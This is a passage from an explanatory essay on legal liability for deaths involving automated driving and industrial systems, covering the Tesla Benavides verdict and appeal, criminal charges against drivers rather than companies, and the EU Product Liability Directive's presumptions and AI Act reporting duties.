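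A judge would probably examine a computer simulation in much the same way. Volvo's simulation of the Tempe crash matched the car's speed and varied Herzberg's path, so its assumption of perfect sensors might be a matter for cross-examination rather than a reason to exclude it. Rule 407 would limit the use of Uber's rerun with its later software. The rule prevents plaintiffs from using a later safety improvement to prove that the original product was defective, though they may use it to show that a better design was feasible if the company denies that. The rule exists so that companies don't delay repairs for fear of a lawsuit.

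### The verdict and the appeal

Bloom dismissed two of the plaintiffs' claims before the trial, including one that Tesla had negligently misrepresented Autopilot. There was no evidence that McGee had seen the company's commercial or heard Musk's statements about it. She let the jury decide whether Autopilot's design was defective and whether Tesla had given adequate warnings. *Tesla Fails to End Florida Lawsuit Over Fatal Model S Crash* (Stempel, 2025) reported that Bloom found enough evidence for jurors to conclude that Autopilot's defects were a "substantial factor" in the injuries.

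Under Florida law, the plaintiffs could prove a design defect by showing that the car was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. They did not have to specify a better design. This made the defect easier to prove, but the jury still had to decide whether the defect had affected the outcome that night.

In August 2025 the jury found against Tesla, assigning 67% of the responsibility to McGee and 33% to Tesla, according to Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla*. Jurors divided the responsibility only after finding it more likely than not that a defect in Autopilot had helped cause the harm. If they had thought there was only a 33% chance of that, Tesla would have owed nothing.

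The percentage determined what Tesla owed in compensation. The jury valued the parents' pain and suffering at $59 million, according to the law firm Hanson Bridgett (2025), and 33% of that is about $19.5 million. Tesla owed Angulo $23.1 million, which implies that the jury put his losses at $70 million. Tesla therefore owed about $42.6 million of a total of $129 million.

The jury added $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish a defendant and deter others. Florida allows these only on "clear and convincing" evidence, a standard between the ordinary civil and criminal ones. Most of the $243 million award therefore had to meet a stricter standard of proof than the finding on cause did.

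Tesla had rejected a $60 million settlement offer, according to Electrek (2026). The company asked Bloom to overturn the verdict or order a new trial, arguing among other things that references to Musk's statements had misled the jury. Insurance Journal (2026) reported that she refused in a decision made public on February 20, 2026, writing that the evidence "more than supports" the verdict.

Tesla's appeal to the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, was pending in July 2026, when the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) and its allies asked the court to throw out the verdict. They argued that it would force carmakers to adopt features that were not standard in the industry. The argument has some merit, since few manufacturers restricted such systems to suitable roads in 2019. But General Motors already did, and in 2017 the NTSB had recommended that Tesla do the same.

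The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the court to at least cut the punitive damages to three times the compensatory damages, according to 凤凰网's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026). The effect depends on which compensatory figure the court uses. Three times Tesla's share is about $128 million, which would reduce the total to about $170 million. Three times the full $129 million is $387 million, well above what the jury awarded.

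*Benavides* is unusual because a jury decided it. Marquette University Law School noted that Tesla won the first trial over a death linked to Autopilot, a case in which the driver had been drinking. Many other cases end in settlements. Carscoops' *Tesla Settles Potentially Costly Lawsuit Over Autopilot Death* (2026) reports that in September 2026 Tesla settled a suit over a 2023 California crash that killed Genesis Giovanni Mendoza Martinez when the Model S he was driving hit a fire truck. The judge had already ruled that the name "Autopilot" was "plausibly misleading". The settlement terms are confidential, and because there was no trial, no court has decided whether Autopilot caused his death.

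### The criminal cases

After the crashes in Tempe and Philadelphia, as in Katy, prosecutors charged the person in the driver's seat but no company. In March 2019 an Arizona prosecutor found no basis for holding Uber criminally liable for Herzberg's death. The following year a grand jury indicted the car's operator for negligent homicide. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment instead, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

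Endangerment means recklessly exposing someone to a substantial risk of death or injury, so a conviction doesn't require proof that the defendant caused a death. A homicide conviction would have required that proof. The operator's lawyers could have argued from the police estimate of visibility that even an attentive driver would have had little time to stop. That argument might not have persuaded a civil jury, but a criminal jury needs only a reasonable doubt to acquit.

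A California case also ended without a trial. In December 2019 a Tesla on Autopilot left a freeway in the Los Angeles suburb of Gardena, ran a red light at 74 mph and hit a Honda Civic, killing two people. Prosecutors charged the driver with two counts of vehicular manslaughter. He pleaded no contest, which means he accepted a conviction without admitting guilt, and the judge gave him two years of probation.

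In 2024 Pennsylvania prosecutors charged the driver in the Philadelphia BlueCruise crash with homicide by driving under the influence, among other offenses. For that charge they have to prove that driving drunk caused the deaths. That could be harder if a car that swerved away had hidden the stopped Hyundai until late, because even a sober driver going as fast as she was might not have stopped in time. Prosecutors could answer that a sober driver would probably not have been speeding through a work zone.

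### Why prosecutors charge the human

These crimes require a guilty state of mind as well as a death. A prosecutor can use a phone record, a blood test or a video of where the driver was looking to show that a driver was reckless or criminally negligent. A company's design comes from many people's decisions over several years, and each person may have acted reasonably given what they knew. Prosecutors generally have to attribute the crime to particular employees or managers before they can attribute it to the company.

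The duties of the person at the wheel are also clearer than the company's. A Level 2 driver must watch the road, and Uber told its operators not to use phones. No federal standard in 2018 or 2019 required a carmaker to monitor the driver's eyes or restrict automation to certain roads, so a prosecutor could not point to a rule the company had broken. Workplace law does set safety rules for employers, which helps explain why Ajin, the Alabama employer whose worker died in a robot cell, pleaded guilty to a crime while Uber faced no charge.

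Causation is also harder to prove against a company than against a driver. A driver who looks away is the most immediate cause of the crash. To show that the car's design encouraged this, a prosecutor has to establish what the driver would have done in a different car, which is difficult to do beyond a reasonable doubt. The company holds most of the evidence on that question, and a local prosecutor may have no engineer who can interpret it.

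Prosecutors can charge a manufacturer over a death. Indiana tried Ford for reckless homicide after three teenagers died in a burning Pinto in 1978, but the jury acquitted the company. A charge of deceiving investigators is easier to prove, because prosecutors don't have to show that the machine caused the harm. In 2024 Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, admitted giving federal regulators a false report about a San Francisco crash in which its car dragged a pedestrian about 20 feet. Cruise agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine for the false report.

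Criminal charges are a poor guide to how much the drivers and the companies each contributed to the deaths, so none of this means that the companies contributed less.

### Europe's presumptions

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) is meant to help claimants get evidence that the manufacturer holds. It covers products, including software, that companies put on the market after December 9, 2026. Injured people, or the families of those who died, still have to prove a defect, the harm and a causal link between the two. But if they present enough evidence to make a claim plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, while protecting its trade secrets.

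The court must presume that the product was defective if:

- the company fails to disclose the evidence;
- the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm; or
- an obvious malfunction caused the harm during ordinary or foreseeable use.

Once the court accepts that there was a defect, it must presume that the defect caused the harm if that kind of harm typically follows from it. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure, the claimant has to show only that a defect, a causal link or both are likely, and the court then presumes what the claimant has shown to be likely. The company can rebut any of these presumptions.

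In a case like *Benavides*, a company that said it could not find data on its own servers would risk a presumption against it, and the claimants would not have to prove that it had acted on purpose. The directive also bars a company from reducing what it owes a victim because a third party, such as an inattentive driver, contributed to the harm. If a court found a defect on the same facts under the directive, the manufacturer would owe Angulo and Benavides Leon's family full compensation and could then try to recover part of it from the driver. Punitive damages, however, are rare in Europe.

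The rule on disclosure helps less when the evidence never existed. In San Antonio, the Ford module that would have recorded what the car detected saved nothing. A company can't disclose a record it doesn't have, so a manufacturer whose cars record little could be safer under this rule than one whose cars record a lot. The presumption that applies when proof is excessively difficult partly corrects this, because missing data makes a defect harder to prove.

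### The case against presumptions

Manufacturers object that a presumption can make them pay for deaths their products did not cause. This will sometimes happen, because the rule exists to decide cases in which the cause is uncertain. Whether the rule is fair depends on how often the presumption is wrong and which side could more easily have produced the evidence.

The directive adds to the uncertainty because it doesn't give a figure for "likely" or define exactly when a difficulty is "excessive". If "likely" means more likely than not, a claimant who proves that much would already have won in an American court. The presumption matters more in a country such as Germany, where a judge normally has to be personally convinced of a fact. National courts could therefore apply the presumption quite differently until the EU's Court of Justice settles what these words mean.

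A presumption may also be very hard to rebut when the product is learned software. An engineer can show that a brake was intact, but showing that a neural network did not contribute to a crash may require rerunning the original version on the original sensor data, which a small supplier might not be able to do even if a large carmaker could. If the cost keeps a good safety system off the market, some people it would have saved will die.

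The most important objection for investigators is that a presumption settles who pays without explaining what happened. A company that loses because it could not produce a log learns that it should keep better logs, which is useful, but it doesn't learn whether its software failed to detect the pedestrian or detected her and did not brake. Engineers need to know which it was to prevent similar deaths.

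These objections are stronger against a broad presumption than against one that penalizes a company for withholding evidence, because the company can avoid that penalty by handing over what it has. The presumption for technical complexity is harder to defend, because a company can do everything the court asks and still face it.

### Reporting deaths under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act responds differently to the same lack of evidence. It requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report a death to the authorities as soon as they establish or suspect that the system caused it, and no later than ten days after learning of the death. Until they have done so, they may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later inquiry into the cause. Such a rule would have mattered in Ionia, where the production line had a new program within hours of Wanda Holbrook's death.

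The duty depends on the Act's rules for high-risk systems. The EU has postponed those rules to December 2, 2027, and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety laws. Even then, the duty will not cover most car crashes, because the Act leaves vehicles largely to the EU's separate approval rules.
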